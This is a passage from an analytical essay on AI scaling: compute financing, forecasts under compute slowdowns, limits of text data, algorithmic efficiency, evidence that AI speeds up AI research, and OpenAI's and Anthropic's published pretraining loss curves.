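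Investors have so far been willing to lend on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Of this debt, $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic. Broadcom has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this if Anthropic stops paying. The other $4.5 billion has no such protection and carries 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI compute.

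The case is good evidence for the next year or two, but weaker after that. Broadcom and Google guarantee the debt because they profit from the same expansion, so a fall in demand would hurt the borrower and its guarantors together. Google also backs similar loans for the buildings. The cloud companies also have less money to spare. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that combined capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put expected capital spending by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion for the year, and said even this would not buy enough compute to meet demand.

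Epoch expects total AI investment to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Once the leading laboratories use most of the world's compute, they could keep increasing their compute fourfold a year only if this investment more than doubled annually. Even doubling from $1 trillion in 2027 would take it to $8 trillion in 2030, which Epoch thinks would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Epoch does not expect progress to stop, because companies that stopped raising their spending would still add better chips every year. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* describes another study, commissioned by Google DeepMind, which found that each of the bottlenecks before 2030 could probably be overcome.

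### What a slowdown would do to capabilities

How much slower compute growth would hold back AI depends partly on whether better methods also need compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that they do. Their model has two equations:

$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $Y$ is the 50% time horizon, $C$ is training compute and $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, so $AC$ is the amount of compute that would give the same result with the original methods. $E$ is the compute that researchers use for experiments. $\lambda$ sets how much experiments help, and $\beta$ sets how much harder new ideas become to find. The forecast follows in three steps:

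1. When experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency settles into growing $\lambda/\beta$ times as fast. If experiments stop growing, progress in methods gradually slows.
2. The time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so $F$ must be a power law, with some exponent $\varepsilon$.
3. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate $g$, the time horizon grows at the rate $\varepsilon(1+\lambda/\beta)g$.

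The rates are logarithmic, so twofold growth a year is half the rate of fourfold growth. Whitfill and colleagues estimate $\varepsilon$ at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$. Together these give a multiplier of 0.89, meaning the time horizon doubles 0.89 times for each doubling of compute. If compute grew fourfold a year, the horizon would double every 6.8 months, close to the seven months METR measured from 2019 to 2025. If compute grew twofold a year, the horizon would double every 13.6 months.

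One forecast of the effect of a slowdown uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029, as the old trend implies. At 80% reliability, they would reach it seven years later than the trend implies. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

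A test of the power law used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which size varied but methods hardly did. A single slope relating compute to time horizon explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon, and 95% after a correction for how well each model divided its compute between size and data. The gains levelled off slightly for the models trained with the most compute. Including that levelling in the forecast increased the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon from two years to seven.

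This forecast depends mostly on its assumption about methods. If researchers rather than experiments are the bottleneck, AI systems that do research could speed up progress without more chips, a possibility excluded by the model's assumptions. Adding only human researchers to the model changes the forecast little. When Whitfill and colleagues did this, halving compute growth cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

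More recent data also fit the multiplier of 0.89 poorly. The time horizon METR measures has doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is about 6.9-fold growth a year. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025, which implies a multiplier of about 1.4. Reinforcement learning may have raised the multiplier, perhaps only temporarily. Slower compute growth would still delay milestones under the higher multiplier, but the dates in the 2025 forecast now look too late.

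### How much text is left

Data grow more slowly than compute but do not have to keep up with it. With the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run that uses $C$ FLOP needs $D = \sqrt{C/0.3}$ tokens. Growing compute 625-fold therefore takes 25 times as much text. If a developer spent all its compute on pretraining:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| $5 \times 10^{26}$, the largest known run | 41 trillion |
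| $2.7 \times 10^{28}$ | 300 trillion |
| $3 \times 10^{29}$, after 625-fold growth | About 1,000 trillion |

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated the stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after allowing for discarding poor text and reusing the rest. It projected that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. The table gives a similar date. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would reach $2.7 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, the amount at which training would use the whole stock, around the start of 2028. Developers who train small models on extra text, to make them cheaper to run, would use up the stock sooner.

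Epoch's 2024 analysis was more optimistic because it also counted images, video and audio. It estimated that the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens would be available by 2030. But Gwern observed that adding images and sound has not made models improve much faster with scale, so a token of video probably doesn't teach a language model as much as a token of text.

Developers can also train on the same text several times. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), with models of up to 9 billion parameters. Up to four passes through the data worked almost as well as the same amount of fresh text. After that, each pass helped less. In their fitted formula, $U$ unique tokens seen once and then repeated $R$ more times are worth

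$$D' = U\left[1 + 15.4\left(1 - e^{-R/15.4}\right)\right]$$

fresh tokens. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text, 16 passes 10.6 times, and no number of passes more than 16.4 times. A developer who already makes four passes could therefore gain at most another factor of 4.4. By the Chinchilla ratio, this would support about 19 times more compute, which is less than two years of growth at the recent rate.

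Other researchers ask what to do when compute is plentiful and text is fixed. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim and colleagues trained small models on just 200 million tokens. Making more passes and enlarging the model eventually raised the loss, because the models overfitted. They prevented this with weight decay about 30 times stronger than usual, the same technique that favoured the general rule over memorised answers in the modular-addition experiments. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Together these changes matched their baseline with about a fifth of the data. Their scaling laws predicted that the advantage would persist with more text, but frontier models train on at least 10,000 times as much. (Better selection of data stretches the supply too.)

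*Synthetic data*, text that a model writes for training, could in principle be unlimited. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang et al., 2025) compared several kinds. At larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster, and models trained only on textbook-style synthetic text did notably worse on many kinds of writing. These results support using synthetic text to supplement human writing, but not to replace it.

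When a model rewrites an article, the result contains no facts about the world that weren't already in the article or the model. A program that checks the model's answers does add information. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, and the program keeps only correct solutions. Each solution it keeps carries $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3, bits of information about which attempts work. Developers can therefore keep generating useful data from checkable problems in coding and mathematics long after they have used up the web, but the method does not extend easily to history or management.

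### The claim that data are 100,000 times too scarce

*Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presented the dispute over data as a debate between a sceptic and a believer. The sceptic argued that, if scaling curves hold, an AI able to write a scientific paper would need about $10^{35}$ FLOP of training, which under the Chinchilla rule requires 100,000 times more data than seems to exist. In the sceptic's view, extra passes over the data, images and better algorithms might yield one-off gains, but not the exponential growth that scaling requires. The sceptic held that only synthetic data or self-play, in which a model learns from its own attempts, could close the gap, and that nobody had shown that either worked at scale.

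The believer replies that reinforcement learning becomes practical once a model is right some of the time. Training can reward the one success in 100 attempts, which raises the success rate to 10% and then 90%, and the model can then try harder problems. Patel leaned towards the believer, giving a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would lead to human-level general AI by 2040. He also thought that models would probably fall well short of that level if synthetic data and self-play failed.

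The 100,000-fold figure depends on a small estimate of the available data. By the Chinchilla ratio, $10^{35}$ FLOP requires about 580,000 trillion tokens, so the sceptic must have counted only about 6 trillion as usable. With Villalobos's estimate of 300 trillion, the shortfall is about 1,900-fold, and with Epoch's wider range it is between 30-fold and 1,400-fold. These gaps are still far too large to close by repeating data. But a run of $10^{35}$ FLOP would also need 500,000 times the compute that Epoch thought feasible by 2030, so a lack of chips and money would stop the project long before a lack of text did.

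The sceptic's bigger mistake was setting the target at $10^{35}$ FLOP by extrapolating from pretraining loss alone. Much of the later progress came from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned from its own attempts, closely matching the believer's account. OpenAI now reports groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems from models that must have used far less than $10^{35}$ FLOP in training.

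The sceptic also doubted that reinforcement learning adds new abilities, and whether it does is still disputed. The effect of a text shortage is mostly untested, because even the largest known run, at the Chinchilla ratio of text to model size, would have needed only about a seventh of the public text that Villalobos and colleagues counted.

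## Better methods, better data and AI's own part in research

Developers who run short of chips or text can still make progress by using what they have more efficiently. *Algorithmic efficiency* measures how little training compute is needed to reach a given level of performance. If last year's methods needed $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to reach a certain score and this year's need $10^{25}$, efficiency has tripled. Multiplying actual compute by the gain in efficiency gives *effective compute*, the amount the old methods would have needed for the same result.

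If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, the reducible loss then halves every 17 months, rather than every 29 months with compute growth alone.

### Why estimates run from 3 to 60 times a year

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a scaling law with an added term for time to the published results of many language models. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That is a gain of just under threefold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. In December 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, put the gain at as much as 60-fold a year. Over two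 years, the first estimate compounds to about 8-fold and the second to as much as 3,600-fold.

Much of the gap comes from measuring different things. Ho and colleagues measured loss, which misses whatever reinforcement learning and longer reasoning add. MIRI's figure is how much less compute a later model needs to match an earlier model's ability. Matching an ability is easier than reaching it first, partly because the later developer can train on a stronger model's answers. Suppose a small model takes $10^{23}$ FLOP to train and matches last year's $10^{25}$ FLOP model because it was trained on answers from a model that took $10^{26}$ FLOP. The measured gain is 100-fold, but nobody could have made the small model with so little compute without the stronger one.

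Fast catch-up by weaker models is good evidence that abilities soon become cheap, but much weaker evidence about how fast the best models will improve, because the best models have no stronger model to learn from. To predict that, I would put more weight on the lower figures, although they leave out later training.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

All of these estimates treat efficiency as a single number for each year. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that efficiency gains depend heavily on the size of the training run. They started from an estimate that methods had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they added and removed the main innovations of that period in small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest came from replacing LSTMs, an older design that reads text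 one token at a time, with transformers. The transformer's loss falls more steeply with compute, so its advantage grows with scale.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reducible loss falls as $C^{-0.10}$ with an old design and as $C^{-0.15}$ with a new one, and that the two are equal at $10^{17}$ FLOP. The old design then needs $\sqrt{C/10^{17}}$ times as much compute to match the new one:

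| Compute used by the new design (FLOP) | Times as much compute the old design needs |
|---|---|
| $10^{17}$ | 1 |
| $10^{19}$ | 10 |
| $10^{21}$ | 100 |
| $10^{23}$ | 1,000 |

A developer who measured this gain at $10^{19}$ FLOP would underestimate its value at the frontier by a factor of 100 or more. The example also shows that better methods and more compute are not independent sources of progress. Part of the measured growth in efficiency comes from running the same new design at larger scales, and that part would stop if compute stopped growing.

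### Data against model design

"Better methods" covers both better networks and better text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran an experiment to separate the two. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took an openly published recipe for building and training a model, and a public collection of text. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The collections ran from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger and more carefully filtered scrape of the web. They trained models on combinations of recipes and collections, using up to $10^{19}$ FLOP.

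Models trained on different text can't be compared fairly by their loss, so Patel and Han used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, they found these gains in efficiency:

| Source of the gain | 2019 to 2025 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0 times | 1.5 times |
| Better models | 3.7 times | 1.2 times |
| Both, if independent | 44 times | 1.9 times |

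Treating the effects of the recipe and the text as independent is a reasonable approximation here, because a fixed effect for each, added together, explained 88% of the variation in scores. The gain from data was 3.24 times the gain from models, but because these gains multiply, they are better compared on a logarithmic scale, where data account for about two-thirds of the total.

The experiment is well controlled but very small, and the largest known training run used about 50 million times as much compute. By the Chinchilla ratio, a run of $10^{19}$ FLOP needs only about 5.8 billion tokens, fewer than even the 2019 collection contains. The result therefore mostly reflects the quality of the text and gives little evidence about the value of having more of it. Some recent collections were also filtered by a program trained to predict which text improves a model's performance, which may favour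 text that helps on tests like those in OLMES.

Patel and Han expect data quality to matter less in large models. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one may do better with a bigger collection of lower average quality. Strict filtering leaves less text, so a developer has to repeat it many times in training. This problem is worse for frontier developers, who train on up to 100 times as much text as the Chinchilla ratio recommends.

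They also warn against concluding that work on model design hardly mattered. Much of it made larger runs possible by keeping training stable or using memory more efficiently. FlashAttention, for example, reorganises the attention calculation to move less data in and out of memory. A comparison at $10^{19}$ FLOP does not measure this benefit, since even the 2019 recipe works at that scale.

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, draws on gains like these in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* to argue that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly, and that the field's faith in scale has led it to neglect other ways to make progress. Small recent models often beat much larger ones from a few years earlier. Patel and Han's results partly support her, since at a fixed budget, better text alone helped as much as using 12 times the compute.

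But a small new model and a large old one differ in both methods and size, so comparing them can't show that size has stopped helping. When small and large models are built with the same methods, the loss still falls with scale. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, some of the best methods also need scale to work well. Hooker's argument is most persuasive against forecasts that use compute alone, because the same number of FLOP produces very different abilities in different years.

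Gains from better data may be harder to sustain than gains from better models, because the supply of text is limited and, as Patel and Han point out, filtering can improve a fixed collection only so far. If synthetic text can't extend the supply, the main source of gains in their experiment would dwindle, though they did not test this and have no particular reason to expect it.

### When research speeds itself up

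AI systems can also help to find the better methods. Whether this makes progress faster and faster, or merely faster, depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. To see how, take Whitfill and colleagues' equation for the growth of algorithmic efficiency, $A$, and replace experimental compute with research effort as a whole, $R$:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \theta R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

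Here $\theta$ is a constant, $\lambda$ is the return on effort, and $\beta$ measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If $\lambda$ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace of progress; $\lambda$ is lower if researchers get in each other's way. If $\beta$ is 1, the same effort produces half the pace once efficiency has doubled.

Now suppose AI does the research, and that better methods increase the amount of useful research in proportion, so that $R$ rises with $A$. The growth rate is then proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, and each doubling of efficiency takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. With $\beta = 1$ and a first doubling that takes 12 months:

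| Doubling | Months if $\lambda = 0.8$ | Months if $\lambda = 1$ | Months if $\lambda = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2nd | 13.8 | 12.0 | 10.4 |
| 3rd | 15.8 | 12.0 | 9.1 |
| 5th | 20.9 | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| 10th | 41.8 | 12.0 | 3.4 |

Growth accelerates only if $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$. In the right-hand column, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years. That is impossible, so some limit missing from the equation would have to prevent it. In the left-hand column, progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

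A speed-up can therefore occur without an accelerating loop. If a company gives its researchers an assistant that doubles their effort once, and both exponents equal 1, the pace of progress doubles immediately. But if effort then stays constant, the pace returns to its earlier level by the time efficiency has doubled.

The need for experiments makes the condition for acceleration harder to meet. Ideas about training have to be tested on real chips, which don't run faster when an AI researcher thinks faster. Suppose research effort is the square root of the product of thinking and experimental compute. If thinking grows in proportion to $A$ while compute stays fixed, effort grows only as $\sqrt{A}$, and acceleration requires $\lambda/\beta$ to be more than 2 instead of more than 1. Whitfill and colleagues used 0.95 for this ratio. That is far below 2 but only just below 1, so a small error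 in the estimate would be enough to change whether the easier condition is met.

Better methods could relax this constraint by reducing the compute each experiment needs. If a test that needed 1,000 chips last year needs 300 this year, the same cluster can run more than three times as many. This works for ideas that researchers can test in small models, but much less well for the kind of gain Gundlach and colleagues describe, which hardly shows up until the run is large. Improvements in data may be the easiest to automate. Patel and Han cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who noted that many past improvements could have been found by training on different text and seeing which model did better.

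### METR's study inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence on whether AI already speeds up AI research comes from one company. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to the passages Zvi quotes, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, and figures on code and the use of AI agents. It also conducted about 15 interviews. Anthropic refused a few requests. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though the companies give it access to their models.

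METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this benchmark index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

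METR's estimate of the speed-up is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had reported in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, whose training ended between July and October 2026.

The estimate also depends on how METR analysed the scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. According to Infobae, METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are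 easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement in general ability, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, redraws METR's chart with different trend lines. Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new and more capable family of models, scored far above Anthropic's earlier models. A single jump with that model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits the data well. On this reading, progress did accelerate, but part of the factor of 1.9 comes from the one-off jump. dprkay's best guess is that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently, though the error bars are wide enough to allow many other explanations.

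### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI, but stresses that this number is very uncertain. If the estimate is right, AI accounts for roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9 years of progress Anthropic made in a year, and everything else accounts for 0.2. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

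The public evidence for the 80% is thin. In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees with access to the most capable internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered this very weak evidence, because staff answered with little thought and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. Suppose a project takes two weeks of coding and two weeks of waiting for a training run. Coding 12 times as fast cuts the total from 28 days to about 15, so the project goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double its speed. A 12-fold gain for individuals could therefore mean a twofold gain for the company, or much less.

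Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a more objective figure: each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier baseline period. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated what the figure would imply if each new line were worth as much as an old one. Under every standard economic model he tried, coding agents alone would have more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. His result depends mostly on new lines being worth as much as old ones, and they may be worth less if AI simply writes longer code.

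Controlled experiments have found much smaller effects, though with older tools. METR (2026) reports that AI made experienced open-source developers take 19% longer on their tasks in early 2025. In a later study, developers from the original group took 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones 4% less, but both results were consistent with no effect. The true gain may be larger, because the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI tended to drop out of the experiment. These trials are weak evidence about Anthropic's 2026 models, but they give a good reason to distrust self-reported gains, which proved unreliable in the first study.

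METR may have had much better evidence than this, but readers can't check it. Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would hurt the company commercially and show others how to go faster. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not settle the matter.

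The study did provide a check on Anthropic's own statements. In August the company had said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

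### A late reasoning speed-up?

A different explanation does not depend on AI helping with research. In 2024, reasoning models roughly doubled the rate at which the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was rising. The blogger nostalgebraist looked at each company separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* and found that this speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled.

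Each company therefore had one doubling, at different times. Nostalgebraist asks why large-scale reinforcement learning, if it caused the first, could not also have caused the second. When OpenAI sped up, nobody credited coding agents, which were not yet good enough to matter. If agents now double the pace of research, OpenAI should have sped up a second time, because it has capable agents too. The frontier would then be moving at four times its original rate, but it is not.

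This argument explains the date of the change better than METR's 80% does, because Anthropic's best agents arrived only after the acceleration had begun. METR partly agrees, since it gives other causes a large role in late 2025. Its 80% applies to October 2026. For both claims to be true, the early causes must have faded while AI's contribution grew, and the total must have stayed close enough to a straight line that the two are hard to tell apart. That is possible, but more complicated than a single late speed-up.

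There are difficulties with nostalgebraist's view too. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in early 2025, well before the company's pace changed. A defender would have to say that the speed-up needs large-scale reinforcement learning and that Anthropic reached that scale later, which only the company's private records could confirm. The comparison with OpenAI is also incomplete, because METR's estimate includes Anthropic's unreleased models and no outsider has the same data for OpenAI.

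Hiring and money could also have contributed. dprkay notes that two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor. A third favoured a cause other than AI, but Anthropic redacted it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) estimates that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI, so Anthropic could expand its research much faster than before.

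The explanations lead to different forecasts. If the pace rose because Anthropic adopted reinforcement learning late, it should level off at about twice the old pace, as OpenAI's did. If it rose because of AI's own work, it could keep rising as the models improve, provided that the return on research effort outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements. METR saw no sign that compute, data or a shortage of ideas would block further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it is not confident in the conclusion.

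## What the laboratories' loss records show from 2022 to 2026

In late 2024, many people in AI believed that pretraining had stopped producing worthwhile gains. They had little evidence, because the leading laboratories kept their losses secret. OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs two years later, and OpenAI's loss had fallen faster in 2026 than in the three years before.

### The reported stall

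The belief began with press reports about unreleased models, which Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* summarised in December 2024. The Information had reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on earlier models by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg had reported that a new version of Gemini was falling short of Google's expectations and that Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus. The companies' releases seemed to confirm these reports, since all three were releasing small and mid-sized models but no dramatically better large ones. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

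Ilya Sutskever offered an explanation that December at NeurIPS, the largest academic conference on machine learning. He said the pretraining era was ending because laboratories had run out of internet text, according to Dean Ball's retelling on the podcast that Lee published. The belief soon reached policy research. In January, Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were basing AI laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs bring more advanced capabilities, even as evidence grew that this approach "may be hitting a wall".

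The research firm SemiAnalysis disputed the reports. It said that Anthropic had finished Claude 3.5 Opus, that the model performed as well as expected for its scale, and that Anthropic was using it privately to generate training data and score answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is plausible given Anthropic's prices, which were $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus model and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If a company can transfer most of a large model's ability to one that costs a fifth as much to use, it has little reason to sell the large one.

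"Hitting a wall" could therefore mean that loss had stopped falling, or only that reducing it further was no longer worth the money. Nobody outside the laboratories could tell which was true.

### OpenAI's figures

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its base models since GPT-3.5. It measured them on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it had kept out of the training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Jakub Pachocki chose this test because OpenAI's researchers rely on it most to judge pretraining progress.

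Anthropic replied on 4 December with Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, was also the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper. He compared several of OpenAI's losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports the figures for four models, which the table combines with three that Pachocki gave:

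| OpenAI model | Date | Loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| The model behind the new mathematical results | 2026 | About 0.76 | – |

Loss barely changed from GPT-4 to o3, except in GPT-4.5. According to Zvi, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, still had a loss close to GPT-4's.

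OpenAI seems to have spent much of the flat stretch in loss adding reinforcement learning and longer reasoning to its existing models, and the AECI score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, which suggests that they share a base model or have very similar ones. The flat stretch does not show that OpenAI kept trying to build better base models and failed.

GPT-4.5 was the exception, because OpenAI trained a much better base model for it. It scored 12 points below o3, but o3 had learned to reason at length and GPT-4.5 had not, so GPT-4o is a fairer comparison. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower. These are only two models, and they differed in more than their pretraining, but the comparison suggests that better pretraining still helped, even though reinforcement learning helped more at the time.

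### The bend in February 2026

OpenAI had published losses for 13 models. METR fitted two connected straight lines to this series, leaving out an unreleased internal model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast, and calls the acceleration very striking.

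Nine months at the new rate would lower the loss by about 0.12, a reduction that would take more than five years at the old rate.

The factor of seven is less certain than the bend. The first line averages a large early drop with a long plateau. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, released at most about a year later, and then hardly changed in most of the models released over the next three years. If METR had started its fit at GPT-4, the early slope would have been flatter and the ratio higher.

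The chart also dates models by release, and a company may hold a finished model for months. If OpenAI trained two models a year apart but released them three months apart, the loss would appear to fall four times as fast as it did.

### Microsoft's figure and Anthropic's curve

Microsoft soon published a loss that is directly comparable with OpenAI's, because it used OpenAI's test set, with permission, and its model divides text into the same tokens. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, said in a statement quoted by Zvi that MAI-2 Base had a loss of 0.819. He placed it in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in 2026. At least two companies had therefore moved well beyond GPT-4.5's level.

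*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the curve covers Anthropic's models from Claude 1 to the most capable system it uses internally, which has the lowest loss. Kaplan warns that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights, because Anthropic measured loss on its own data and in its own units.

Suppose OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss figures differ only because Anthropic's tokens are 20% longer. Equally good predictions then give Anthropic a 20% higher loss per token, because each token contains more text. A fall of 0.10 on OpenAI's scale becomes 0.12 on Anthropic's, but a sevenfold increase in the rate of decline is sevenfold on both. Different test data are a bigger problem, because if one company tests on code and the other on prose, their loss curves can have different shapes even if their models are equally good.

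Loss falls over time in both curves, and both include a period in which ability rose while loss stayed almost the same. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses, but their AECI scores are 130, 133 and 140. These models came out between June 2024 and February 2025, during OpenAI's loss plateau. The overlap makes it less likely that the plateau was peculiar to OpenAI or to its test data.

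METR's finding of a sevenfold acceleration covers only OpenAI, because METR published it ten days before Anthropic released its curve. Confirming it at Anthropic would require a similar fit to Anthropic's losses, preferably with the date each model finished training.

### Could the measurement be misleading?

Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. Zvi, who reports this concern, doubts it but thinks it is possible. He adds that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

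A small test set causes random error, though probably not enough to produce the bend. Suppose the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2, and the test contains 100,000 tokens. If the tokens were independent, the standard error of the average would be $2/\sqrt{100{,}000}$, or about 0.006. Tokens in the same file are not independent, so the real error would be larger. But every model is tested on the same tokens, which makes the measured differences between models more precise. The drop from GPT-4 to the 0.76 model is 0.15, about 24 times that standard error.

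A change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, could distort the earlier part of the curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer called cl100k, while GPT-4o used o200k, which has a larger vocabulary and so tends to produce fewer, longer tokens. OpenAI may not have corrected for the switch. Suppose a million bytes of code make 300,000 tokens with the old tokenizer and 285,000 with the new one:

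| | Tokens | Loss per token | Total loss | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, old tokenizer | 300,000 | 0.910 | 273,000 | 0.394 |
| An equally good model, new tokenizer | 285,000 | 0.958 | 273,000 | 0.394 |
| GPT-4o, new tokenizer | 285,000 | 0.904 | 257,640 | 0.372 |

In this invented case, GPT-4o would be clearly better than GPT-4, although the published losses differ by only 0.006. Bits per byte, the measure Suleyman suggests for future comparisons, avoids the problem by dividing the total loss by the length of the text (and by $\ln 2$, to convert it to bits):

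$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L \times \text{tokens}}{\text{bytes} \times \ln 2}$$

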